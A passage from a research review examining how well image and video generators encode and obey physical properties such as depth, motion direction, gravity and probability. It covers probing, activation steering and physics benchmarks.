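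These scores are high but less informative than the gravity scores, because the launch position is visible in the first frame and two frames are enough to work out the velocity. The plain animations probably also explain why a whole-frame average worked so well here, whereas it gave only 0.64 to 0.78 for speed in Kneifl and colleagues' rolling scenes.

### From simulation to real video

Some properties of a material are visible only when it moves. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested three of them: the elasticity of a bouncing ball, the viscosity of a spreading liquid and the friction on a sliding object. Elasticity is the square root of the ratio of bounce height to drop height.

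They compared V-JEPA 2 with DynamiCrafter, an image-to-video generator. They obtained DynamiCrafter's activations by adding noise to the videos. Their readout is far more powerful than a linear probe. It learns which tokens to attend to in every layer, and for each property they trained it on 10,000 simulated videos. For reference, they also measured each property directly, for example by tracking the ball's height. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values.

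| Property | Source | Similar simulations | New views and settings | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Elasticity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Elasticity | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Viscosity | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Viscosity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Viscosity | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
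| Friction | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Friction | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Friction | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The generator transferred to new simulated views better than the encoder did, but both did poorly on real videos. Errors of gain and offset don't affect correlation, so recalibrating as Kneifl and colleagues did could not improve these results. With a correlation of 0.10, R² can be at most 0.01.

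Comparing two videos was easier than predicting a value. On pairs of real videos from the same viewpoint, DynamiCrafter's readout had an AUC of 0.97 for identifying which video showed more friction and 0.93 for viscosity. A shared viewpoint removes the need to work out the scale of the scene. Elasticity remained difficult, with an AUC of 0.61.

The poor results for friction came at least partly from the readout. When Zhan, Ma and colleagues trained it further on real videos of other objects and surfaces, with the generator still frozen, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.80. DynamiCrafter's activations therefore contained usable information about friction in real videos. The original readout had been trained on simulations with friction coefficients only up to 0.2, while the real ones went up to 0.54, so it had to extrapolate to higher friction as well as from simulated to real video. The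 improved score comes from only two objects on three surfaces, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

### On and off the sampling path

Probes of two large generators still predicted speed, direction and gravity with an R² of 0.9 or more when noise was added. This is further evidence against Esmati and colleagues' claim that physical information is readable only on the exact sampling path.

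A narrower claim could still hold, that detecting plausibility requires the exact path but detecting speed does not. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence against that too. When they also tried adding noise directly, plausible and implausible videos remained partly separable in the middle layers, even under heavy noise. Their scores were modest, though, so staying close to the path may help. The studies used different clips and labels, and Kneifl and colleagues also gave their networks a clean first frame. To settle this, someone would have to probe one generator on one set of clips with both methods.

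Activations recorded from existing videos with added noise may not show what a generator computes while it makes a new video, and fewer studies record activations during generation. Ghorbani did so for models that generate human movement, and could predict from the activations a fifth of the way through denoising how fast the body would fall in a jump, with an R² of about 0.4. Kneifl and colleagues changed the activations during generation, which sometimes reversed the direction in which a ball rolled. They have not managed to control speed or gravity this way.

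## Changing the activations to test whether the model uses them

A generator can encode a quantity in its activations without using it. Suppose two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal a marble's speed, but the later layers use only $h_1$ to generate the marble. A probe on $h_2$ would predict the speed perfectly, yet doubling $h_2$ would leave the video unchanged.

Changing the activations can show whether the model uses them if researchers keep the prompt and starting noise the same, so that any difference in the output comes from the change. Changing most activations affects the output in some way, though, so a convincing test also needs a comparison, such as an equally large change in another direction.

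### Moving an object in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion uses the two properties they had decoded, the mask of the main object and relative depth. They shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in images 512 pixels wide. Then they generated the image again and adjusted the activations $h$ until the frozen probe $p$ predicted the shifted mask $m'$:

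$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h),\,m')}{\partial h}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment. Because the probe is linear, the gradient at each cell points along the probe's weights, although the optimiser rescales the gradient's components. After each edit, the network continued its computation from the edited activations.

The edits covered the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net during the first five of 15 sampling steps. Editing more steps made almost no difference, and edits at late steps could not move the object, which fits the evidence that the layout forms early.

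The experiment used five random shifts for each of 371 test images, producing 1,855 edited images. TRACER then located the main object in each one. The median Dice score between this object and the shifted mask was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the unedited image. The second score is well above zero because many objects are larger than the shift. Random damage to the image cannot easily explain the improvement, since it would not tend to move objects towards the chosen places.

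For depth, Chen and colleagues shifted the whole depth map and edited the activations in every self-attention layer during the first three steps. The median RMSE between the shifted map and the image's depth was 0.63 with the edit and 1.02 without it.

TRACER and MiDaS scored these results and had also supplied the probes' labels, so an edit could score well because of their errors. This is a minor worry for position, because objects have plainly moved in the published examples. The depth result has a bigger problem, because shifting a depth map moves the outline of everything in it. The error would therefore fall even if the edit changed only where objects appear in the image and not how far away they look.

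A smaller experiment separates the two better. Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth to another part of the map and gradually increased its distance. A second object appeared there in the image, and increasing its distance made it blurrier in some examples and smaller in another. But they had also shrunk the distant object in the map to match perspective, so its smaller size in the image doesn't show that the model applied perspective itself. The blur is better evidence because the map didn't specify it, but it comes from a few examples made by hand.

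### Reversing a rolling ball

Kneifl and colleagues tried to make a ball that would have rolled left roll right. Instead of averaging over the ball's tokens, they fitted a much larger linear probe with separate weights for every token in the video, which gives a vector $d_s$ for each token position $s$. During generation, they rotated each token's activations $h_s$ part of the way towards that vector:

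$$h_s \leftarrow \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,h_s + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,d_s$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h_s$ and $d_s$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that angle to rotate by, which was about a quarter in these experiments. They applied the push in one block and only during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, when the latent was still very noisy.

The test used 52 random seeds for which the ball rolled left without steering. Each seed fixes the starting noise. The prompt allowed the ball to leave by either edge. For comparison, Kneifl and colleagues also tried a prompt that specified the right edge, and steering towards leftward motion. An object detector tracked the ball, and a program classified its motion as left, right or unclear.

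| Change | Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards rightward motion | Ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt specifies the right edge | Ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push towards leftward motion | Ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push towards leftward motion | Ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The rightward push worked in a sizeable minority of clips in all three models. It clearly outperformed the prompt in CogVideoX and Open-Sora, but with 52 seeds, the difference in Wan could be due to chance.

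The last row shows that the pushes also damaged the videos. A leftward push should have little effect on a ball that already rolls left, yet in Open-Sora two thirds of the clips no longer had clear leftward motion. The unclear clips include vertical motion, degraded video and extra objects. Pushing the activations by the same amount in a random direction would show how often such damage alone reverses the ball, without also pulling it left as the leftward push does.

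It is also uncertain whether the push changes a stored value for the ball's direction or just places the ball along a rightward path. The push has a separate vector for every position, so it can specify where a right-rolling ball should be in each frame.

Reversing the ball by applying the same vector to every token would be better evidence of a stored direction, but this did not work. Weak vectors reversed the ball no more often than chance, and stronger ones ruined the video before the ball turned. Kneifl and colleagues point out that the ball occupies only a few tokens. In one pattern they measured, averaging over all tokens kept only about 3 per cent of the total squared strength, so a stronger vector mostly disturbs the background.

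They could not steer speed or gravity for the same reason. The probes that predict these quantities well use averaged activations, and 200 videos were too few to fit probes with separate weights for every token. The failure to steer gravity is therefore weak evidence about whether the generators use it.

Kneifl and colleagues suggest that a few unusually large activations may also interfere with uniform pushes. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) found that one component of Wan 1.3B's activations peaked at 59 times its average. Adjusting that component at selected tokens improved video quality, while adjusting an ordinary component had almost no effect or reduced quality. The size and location of a push can evidently matter a great deal, though these tests measured general video quality, not control over motion.

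### Attention heads that fix a path

In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a generator that determine an object's path. They mainly used Wan 1.3B with a prompt describing a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. With some seeds, the ball bounces in mid-air, floats or freezes.

They began with cross-attention, which connects the video's tokens to the words of the prompt. Each of Wan's 30 layers has 12 cross-attention heads, which are parallel units with their own attention patterns. A head's attention to the word "basketball" can show where the ball will be. At first it highlights several candidate places in each frame, but by about step 5 of 50 it has settled on one.

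Li and colleagues measured how closely each head's attention followed the ball's final path, and estimated how much each head affected the model's output around the ball. They then set the output of selected heads to zero. Removing the heads that scored high on both measures made the path collapse. Removing heads that followed the path but had little estimated effect shifted the ball's starting position slightly and left the rest of its motion unchanged. A head's attention can therefore follow the path closely even when the head isn't needed to produce it.

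Most heads that did not follow the path affected only static features such as the ball's size. The exception was a group that included many heads from the first two layers. Removing the whole group stopped the ball from moving, but removing only the group's heads in later layers left the path unchanged.

The researchers judged these videos by eye. They showed similar results for another seed and for a wooden cube sliding down a slope, and reported that the pattern holds in the great majority of cases.

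To explain the impossible motion, Li and colleagues turned to self-attention, through which the frames coordinate. Wan encodes each token's position by rotating parts of its activations through angles that depend on its place in the video. For two tokens with the same content, one part of the match between them is proportional to

$$\cos(\lambda\,\Delta\,\theta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between them along one axis, $\theta$ is now a fixed frequency, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. Adding up many frequencies gives a match that tends to weaken with distance, so tokens favour the same place in other frames.

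In one failed clip, the ball's position in one frame settled early, high in the air. In a later frame, a lower, more plausible position scored highest at step 2. At step 3, a position close to the one already fixed scored higher, and the ball ended up hanging in the air. Li and colleagues conclude that attention to nearby positions overrode the model's knowledge of physics. But the candidates' scores fluctuate a lot at this stage, and in a successful clip the position that eventually lost also led briefly. The plausible position's short lead is therefore weak evidence that the model encoded where the ball should go.

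If attention weakens too quickly with distance, reducing $\lambda$ should improve the physics, because at $\lambda = 0.7$ two tokens 10 cells apart interact as if they were 7 apart. Li and colleagues tested this prediction by applying this change to height and width in the first five denoising steps, without retraining the model. On 343 prompts, human raters who did not know which version had made each video judged the physics correct in 39.9 per cent of videos, up from 29.5 per cent without the change.

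That is a substantial gain, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Rewriting the prompts raised the score further, to 44.3 per cent, without changing the attention. A more specific test would apply the same change later in denoising, when the path should already be fixed and the change should help little if the explanation is right. The best results on the basketball clips also required a different value of $\lambda$ for each case, and the motion was often unstable. When the researchers let the model learn its own values, about half of the heads' values moved above 1 and half below, and the physics did not improve noticeably.

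### Sensitive blocks and readable blocks

Esmati and colleagues compared the blocks where plausibility is easiest to decode with the blocks that matter most during generation. They regenerated 180 plausible clips and added random noise $\epsilon$ to the output of one block at every denoising step:

$$\tilde h = h + 0.5\,\sigma(h)\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation of each token's activations, so the noise has the same relative strength in every block. They then ran the sampler backwards from each new video and used their plausibility probes to measure how much less plausible the video had become.

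| Model | Block where plausibility is easiest to decode | Blocks most sensitive to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B | 22 of 30 | 0 to 8, especially 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 21 of 30 | The first few |
| LTX-2B | 17 of 28 | Early and late blocks |

The most sensitive blocks are therefore not the most readable ones. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the networks establish physical structure early, but that it becomes easiest to read only later.

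Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Random noise damages everything a block carries, including colour, texture and the objects' shapes. Noise added after block 3 of Wan also passes through 26 more blocks, while noise added after block 22 passes through only seven, so early damage has more chance to spread. In LTX, the late blocks may instead be sensitive because noise added there has little chance of being corrected before it reaches the output. To show that a block matters for physics in particular, the experiment would need to compare the loss of plausibility with the loss of general image quality.

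Using the probes to judge the results is a further problem. They were not trained on damaged videos, so a higher "implausible" score may only mean that a video looks unfamiliar. The 180 clips also appear to be all the physically possible clips in the IntPhys development set, most of which were used to fit the probes. The probes may therefore have been overconfident about the originals, which would make almost any change look harmful.

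Joseph and colleagues ran a more specific test on video encoders. About a third of the way through the networks, they found attention heads that mostly combine information from nearby places and moments. Suppressing this local processing substantially reduced performance on physics tasks and on tasks that depend on the order of frames. It hardly affected the classification of ordinary photographs, which general damage to the networks would also have harmed. Nobody has shown that generators contain similar heads.

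### When the probe judges its own push

An encoder produces no video, so a steering experiment on one needs another way to measure success. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, used a plausibility probe on layer 5 of VideoMAE both to choose the push and to judge its effect. The push adds a multiple of the probe's normalised weights, $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$, to every token. The probe's score before its final conversion to a probability then becomes

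$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = w \cdot h + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

A large enough $\alpha$ must therefore make the probe classify any video as impossible, and a large enough negative $\alpha$ must make it classify any video as possible. Alam reports this result, but it would occur even if the rest of the network did not use the probe's direction.

Alam also found that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concluded that the physics representation is located at or before layer 5. But the probe reads layer 5, so changes at later layers cannot affect its output. Pushes at layers 0 to 4 changed the probe's output, which is slightly more informative because their effect had to pass through the layers in between. A separate task that depends on the encoder's final output would be a fairer test.

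Such networks may also represent motion along more than a single direction in their activations. Joseph and colleagues found that they had to make coordinated changes along dozens of dimensions to control the direction of motion in their encoders.

### Properties with causal evidence

The best causal evidence is for where objects appear. Changing the activations moved the main object in Stable Diffusion's images and redirected a rolling ball in videos from three generators. Some of the evidence for depth is also causal, but most of it could reflect the position of objects rather than their distance. In StyleGAN, a different kind of generator, fixed changes to the latent code can relight a scene, which is causal evidence for lighting.

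Plausibility is easy to decode, but the noise experiments do not separate it from general video quality. For speed, momentum and gravity, the evidence so far comes only from decoding. The same is true of surface normals, support, shadows and occlusion in image diffusion models, and of three-dimensional points and camera pose in video generators.

Kneifl and colleagues suggest steering other quantities by changing the activations only at the tokens on the moving object. This would require locating the object while the video is still mostly noise. The cross-attention maps studied by Li and colleagues might help, since the maps show the ball's path after about a tenth of the denoising steps.

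## How well the generated images and videos obey geometry and physics

A generator could use its representation of a ball's position and still draw the ball falling at the wrong speed. Probes and interventions might miss that mistake, so researchers also measure the finished images and videos.

### Lines, perspective and shadows

In a photograph, parallel lines that run away from the camera all head towards one point. Suppose a line starts at $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and runs in the direction $(d_1, d_2, d_3)$, where the third coordinate is the distance in front of the camera. An ideal camera shows the point $s$ units along the line at the image position

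$$\left(\frac{a_1 + s\,d_1}{a_3 + s\,d_3},\ \frac{a_2 + s\,d_2}{a_3 + s\,d_3}\right)$$

As $s$ grows, the starting point matters less, and the position approaches $(d_1/d_3,\ d_2/d_3)$. This *vanishing point* depends only on the direction, so the long edges of a table and the floorboards parallel to them must share it.

Shadows follow a similar rule. If a single lamp lights a room, you can draw a line in the picture from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that casts it, and the line will lead to the lamp. If the lines for one chair meet at a different point from the lines for another, the same lamp can't have cast both shadows.

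*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether generated images have the same geometry as photographs. Captioning models described 525,000 photographs of rooms and streets, and four generators made new images from the captions. The researchers then trained three classifiers to tell the photographs from the images made by one generator, Kandinsky 3. None of the classifiers received the images' pixels. The first received only the straight line segments in each image. The second received a perspective field, which describes how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points. The third received the outlines of objects and their shadows.

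Generated images can also have telltale textures. To control for these, the researchers trained another classifier on the pixels and selected the images on which it did no better than chance. On those images, the line classifier still had an AUC of 0.82 for rooms, and the perspective classifier had an AUC of 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The classifiers also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, which were not in their training data, but not on images from DeepFloyd.

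A classifier can tell generated images from real ones without finding a geometric error, though. If a generator tends to show rooms straight on, its lines will differ from those in ordinary photographs even when they all meet where they should. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines and shadows were enough to separate the two kinds of image better than chance. Heat maps of what the classifiers relied on do pick out real errors, including two chairs with shadows from different light sources, but these are selected examples. The experiment is better evidence that the geometry differs than of how often it is wrong. All six generators date from 2023, so the result may not apply to current ones.

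These errors are compatible with the successful probes. Zhan and colleagues could tell from Stable Diffusion's activations which shadow belongs to which object, but a network can encode that pairing and still draw the shadow at the wrong angle. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that correct perspective and shadows require very precise coordination between distant parts of an image. They speculate that generators will need a different design, not just more data, to achieve this coordination.

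### Filmed experiments

For video, the best-known comparison with real footage is Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*. They filmed 66 experiments on solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, each from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The generator receives the opening of the video, or just one frame if it can't accept more, and has to produce the next five seconds. The researchers chose that frame to leave the outcome open. In the domino video, for example, the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second.

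Three of the four metrics measure where the picture changes. The simplest marks every place where something moved at any time, and divides the area that the real and generated videos share by the area that either of them covers:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

If motion covers 100 cells in each video and the videos share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The other two motion metrics also measure when the motion happens and how much occurs in each place. The fourth metric compares pixel values.

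Real experiments don't repeat exactly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed each one twice. The two takes had an average overlap of 0.68, and the final score is scaled so that the agreement between real takes equals 100. In January 2025, VideoPoet, which received several seconds of video as input, had the best score, 29.5. Runway Gen 3 was the best generator working from a single frame, with 22.8, and the first Sora came last with 10.0.

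More recent scores come from *Physics-IQ Verified*, in which Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark. Of the 198 videos used as targets, 69 had unclear or incorrect prompts, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the unrelated movement from the comparison and gave every video equal weight. The table shows how six generators, each working from a single frame, scored before and after these changes.

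| Generator | Original benchmark | Verified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |

On the original scoring, the best single-frame result rose from 22.8 to 35.4 in a little over a year, but it is still far from 100. The ranking of the generators depends a good deal on the prompts. Sora 2's score doubled with better prompts, largely because the camera stayed still when it was supposed to. The same product can also change over time. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in one run in October 2025, more than any generator in the table, but by December it scored 13.5.

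A video can also score low when its physics is right. Rädsch and colleagues note that a plausible video can lose points because it differs from the recording it is compared with. A camera movement or a cut to another shot also lowers the score, and Motamed and colleagues noticed that the first Sora often added such cuts.

The Physics-IQ paper is best known for concluding that realism and physical understanding are unrelated. It measured realism by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pick the generated video from a pair containing one real and one generated video. Gemini was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to guessing, but 86.9 per cent of the time for one version of Lumiere. Sora's videos were thus the most realistic, yet they had the lowest physics score. This shows that a realistic look doesn't guarantee correct physics, but the comparison had too few models to show that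 the two are unrelated. With only eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the measured one was −0.46.

### Inside and outside the training range

Outsiders don't know what commercial generators were trained on, so when one fails on the dominoes, they can't tell how much the scene differed from its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own diffusion models from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, in which objects move and collide according to classical mechanics. The models received the first frames and had to predict the rest.

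Kang and colleagues tested the models in three conditions. When the test videos came from the same range as the training videos, the predictions were perfect. When the test videos combined familiar elements in new ways, scaling up training measurably improved the predictions. When the test videos fell outside the training range, the models failed even after scaling.

When the models failed, they imitated the closest training example instead of applying a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every disc in training moves at 1 to 4 units per second, and the first frames of a test video show a disc moving at 6. With no force on it, the disc should keep its speed, but a model that imitates the closest example will slow it to about 4.

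Kang and colleagues found that colour counted most in determining which training example was "closest", followed by size, velocity and shape. If all the red discs in training were fast and all the blue ones slow, the model would tend to slow down a fast blue disc, because colour counts more than velocity. This order makes little sense as physics, since colour has no effect on how a disc moves. It may come from the training error, because a wrong colour affects every pixel of an object, while a slightly wrong shape affects only the pixels near its edge.

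Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video generators to discover fundamental physical laws. I expect this to hold less firmly for large generators than for the small ones they tested. When there are only a few kinds of motion to learn, memorized cases fit the training data as well as a law does, so training doesn't favor the law. A large generator is trained on videos of falling apples, divers and rain, at many distances and frame rates. Memorizing all of these separately takes more capacity, so a general rule might be the more compact solution.

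The perfect scores inside the training range may be more relevant to large generators than the failures outside it. They show that a model can predict motion without error and still have no general rule. Most everyday scenes probably fall well inside the range of a large generator's training data, so a convincing video of a dropped apple is weak evidence that it has learned a law of gravity.

The small models' order of priorities may not carry over to larger models either. When Motamed and colleagues gave Lumiere a video of a red pool table, the table turned green as soon as Lumiere began generating. Lumiere seems to have imitated a familiar case, but it kept the object and changed the colour, which was the property that counted most in the small models.

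### Objects that fall too slowly

Some tests compare a generated video with an equation instead of a recording. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) introduced one called Morpheus, which starts from filmed laboratory experiments and extracts the paths of objects from the generated continuations. According to Rädsch and colleagues, it then uses neural networks constrained by the equations of motion to check whether each path fits those equations and conserves quantities such as energy and angular momentum. *PhySimCode* (2026) lists Sora, Cosmos and Wan 2.1 among the generators it covers. Morpheus gives a more specific diagnosis than Physics-IQ, but it needs a clear path to follow, so it can't score a splash or a ball that dissolves halfway down.

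Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, focused on gravity. They gave six generators a rendered image of a sports ball 0.5 to 4 metres above the ground and measured the time $t$ until it landed. For a fall from height $h$, the effective gravity in the video is $2h/t^2$. This averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. Stating the ball's height and size in the prompt did not help much.

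The effective gravity measured from a video depends on when the timing starts. If it starts at the first frame, a ball that hangs in the air for half a second and then falls one metre normally would have an effective gravity of about 2.2 m/s². A video also has no fixed scale or speed, so the generator may have produced a correct fall in slow motion. To test this, Thozhiyoor and colleagues sped up all of a generator's videos by the same factor. The average for Google's Veo 3 rose to 9.4 m/s², but individual videos ranged from 1.3 to 29.1, so a uniform slowdown doesn't explain the errors.

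A better test has two identical balls in the same video, released together from different heights. Both have the same $g$, which therefore cancels:

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

The scale and the playback speed cancel as well. The researchers also measured how many more frames the upper ball took than the lower ball to fall the lower ball's drop height. The difference should be zero, even if both balls hang in the air for a moment before falling.

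| Generator | Effective gravity, mean (m/s²) | Effective gravity, median (m/s²) | Extra frames for the upper ball, mean | Extra frames, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.8 | −35 to 23 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.0 | −36 to 30 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.7 | −42 to 28 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.2 | −35 to 30 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.2 | −14 to 16 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | −1.0 | −8 to 4 |
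| Wan 14B with adapter | 5.51 | 5.63 | 0.1 | −5 to 3 |

At 24 frames per second, 24 extra frames last one second, longer than a real ball takes to fall four metres. The ranges are therefore stronger evidence against the generators than the averages, in which early and late balls partly cancel out. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also argue that larger models are worse, but their evidence is two pairs of models with fairly small differences in the medians.

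The last two rows show the effect of a low-rank update trained on 100 videos of a single falling ball. It more than tripled the average gravity in Wan 5B's videos and made pairs of balls fall much more evenly, although no training video had two balls. It also slightly improved the paths of objects in 361 real scenes. Thozhiyoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator already had the knowledge but that it was underweighted. They may be right, but as with depth maps, success with few examples doesn't show whether training elicited the knowledge or taught it. The training and test balls fell from the same range of heights, so the update could also have learned how long a fall from each height should take. Drops from outside that range, such as from 10 metres, would better test whether it learned the law.

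### Changing one condition

A generator can also produce a plausible video that doesn't follow the prompt. If a prompt to brake gently and a prompt to brake hard give the same video of a car stopping, a benchmark that scores each video separately might pass both.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on 319 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair start from the same real frame, taken from a driving or robotics data set, but differ in one physical condition. In one pair, a van drives alongside the camera car, which then accelerates in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Neither prompt includes the result, so the generator has to infer which vehicle ends up ahead. The scoring checks whether each video follows its prompt, obeys basic physics and keeps the scene unchanged, and whether the two videos differ in the right way.

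None of the nine generators scored above 52 per cent on the paired measure, and the four open ones scored near 28 per cent. Many did much better when Cai and colleagues scored the videos separately. The generators scored highest on changes in the force or extent of an action, at 40.4 per cent, and lowest on changes in surface friction, at 14.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that generators respond to changes that are easy to see rather than to those with simpler physics. However, a subtle skid is also harder for the judge, another AI model, to notice. The paired score also combines several abilities, so a generator may fail because it didn't follow the prompt rather than because it got the physics wrong.

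### Chance outcomes

A starting image can have several correct continuations. For example, a rolled die should land on each face about equally often, so a generator that always shows a four is wrong even if every roll looks perfect.

Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, tested this with nine scenes whose probabilities are known. For each scene, six generators made 32 videos from the same image and prompt, with different random seeds. The researchers measured the distance between the observed frequencies $\hat p_i$ and the correct probabilities $p_i$:

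$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\hat p_i - p_i\right|$$

The distance is the share of outcomes that would have to change to make the frequencies right. A die that always lands on the same face has a distance of 5/6, or 0.83. The table gives the distances for three scenes, and its last row gives the average distance that 32 fair draws would produce by chance.

| Generator | Ball at a fork (2 outcomes) | Die (6 outcomes) | Lottery ball (20 outcomes) |
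|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Fair draws | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Veo 3.1's die landed on the same face in all 32 videos. HappyHorse split the balls at the fork exactly evenly but did almost as badly as Veo with the die, so success in one scene is a poor guide to success in another. Luck could easily explain Cosmos's poor lottery result, which rests on only seven readable videos. Across all scenes, 28 of the 44 combinations with enough readable videos differed significantly from the correct probabilities. With a double pendulum, no generator produced more than three usable videos out of 32, mostly because the rods bent or broke.

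*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on 50 scenarios and found similar problems. In the 25 scenarios with known probabilities, the average distance was 0.31. Accurate generators would almost never have averaged above 0.09 by chance. The other 25 scenarios have a known list of possible outcomes but no known probabilities, and the generators produced between 42 and 72 per cent of those outcomes. Generating more videos uncovered more outcomes but hardly improved the probabilities.

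Pu and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 on videos of a falling pencil. A pencil balanced upright should fall left or right equally often, while one that already leans left should always fall left. Wan 2.2 made the leaning pencil fall right in about 41 per cent of readable videos. They then trained five versions of Wan on different mixtures of pencils falling left and right. When 80 per cent of the training pencils fell left, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left nearly every time. When 20 per cent fell left, the upright pencil came closer to even odds, but the leaning one fell right half the time. None of the five versions got both cases right. Training changed how often pencils fell left overall but did not make the direction depend properly on the tilt.

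Irrelevant changes also affected the results. When Pu and colleagues added distracting text to a picture of a Galton board, in which balls bounce down through rows of pegs, the balls landed in different places.

### Where automated judges may err

Several of these results depend on an AI model's judgments of the videos. In *CaliBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments matched people's on 93.8 per cent of 162 videos. In *PAWBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's judgments matched people's on 81.3 per cent of the videos for which both gave a clear outcome. The remaining 18.7 per cent is a fairly high error rate for a study of probabilities.

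Random mistakes by the judge would usually make an unfair die look fairer, because they spread the outcomes out, so they are unlikely to explain why a generator seems to produce the same face every time. They could distort the results more where only one outcome is correct, as with the leaning pencil. But for two of the retrained versions of Wan, the judge never reported that this pencil fell right, so it can't have misread many of those videos.

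Unreadable videos may cause a bigger problem, because both studies leave them out when calculating probabilities. If a generator often smears the ball when it lands in an outer slot, the remaining videos will show too many balls in the middle. Sadeghi and colleagues assume that such failures are unrelated to the outcome and consider this likely for their scenes, but it may not always hold.

Yes-or-no judgements can also miss errors of degree. *WorldModelBench*, by Li, Fang and colleagues, includes five laws, one of which is that objects must not violate gravity, for example by floating. A ball that falls at a fifth of the normal rate might pass. The researchers collected 67,000 human labels and trained a small judge that predicted violations with 9.9 per cent less error than GPT-4o. Training a generator with the judge's scores improved its results. However, a generator trained this way may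 learn to avoid only the errors that its judge detects, so a separate measurement is needed to show that its physics has improved.

Object-tracking software also makes mistakes. Thozhiyoor and colleagues manually checked the videos with an effective gravity above 50 and removed those in which tracking had failed. Unless they also checked the very slow falls, some tracking errors may remain among the low gravity values. The medians, which are less sensitive to such errors, are even lower than the averages.

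### Why good activations can come with bad output

Part of the gap arises because the two kinds of test measure different abilities. When Kneifl and colleagues decoded gravity, the network received a noisy version of the whole video, so the ball's acceleration could be measured from the input. In the falling-ball test, the generator receives one frame and has to supply the acceleration. A network could be good at the first task and bad at the second, just as someone can time a fall with a stopwatch without knowing how long it should take.

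Sampling explains some of the rest. Most generators use *classifier-free guidance*, in which the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_{\text{no prompt}} + s\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{no prompt}})$$

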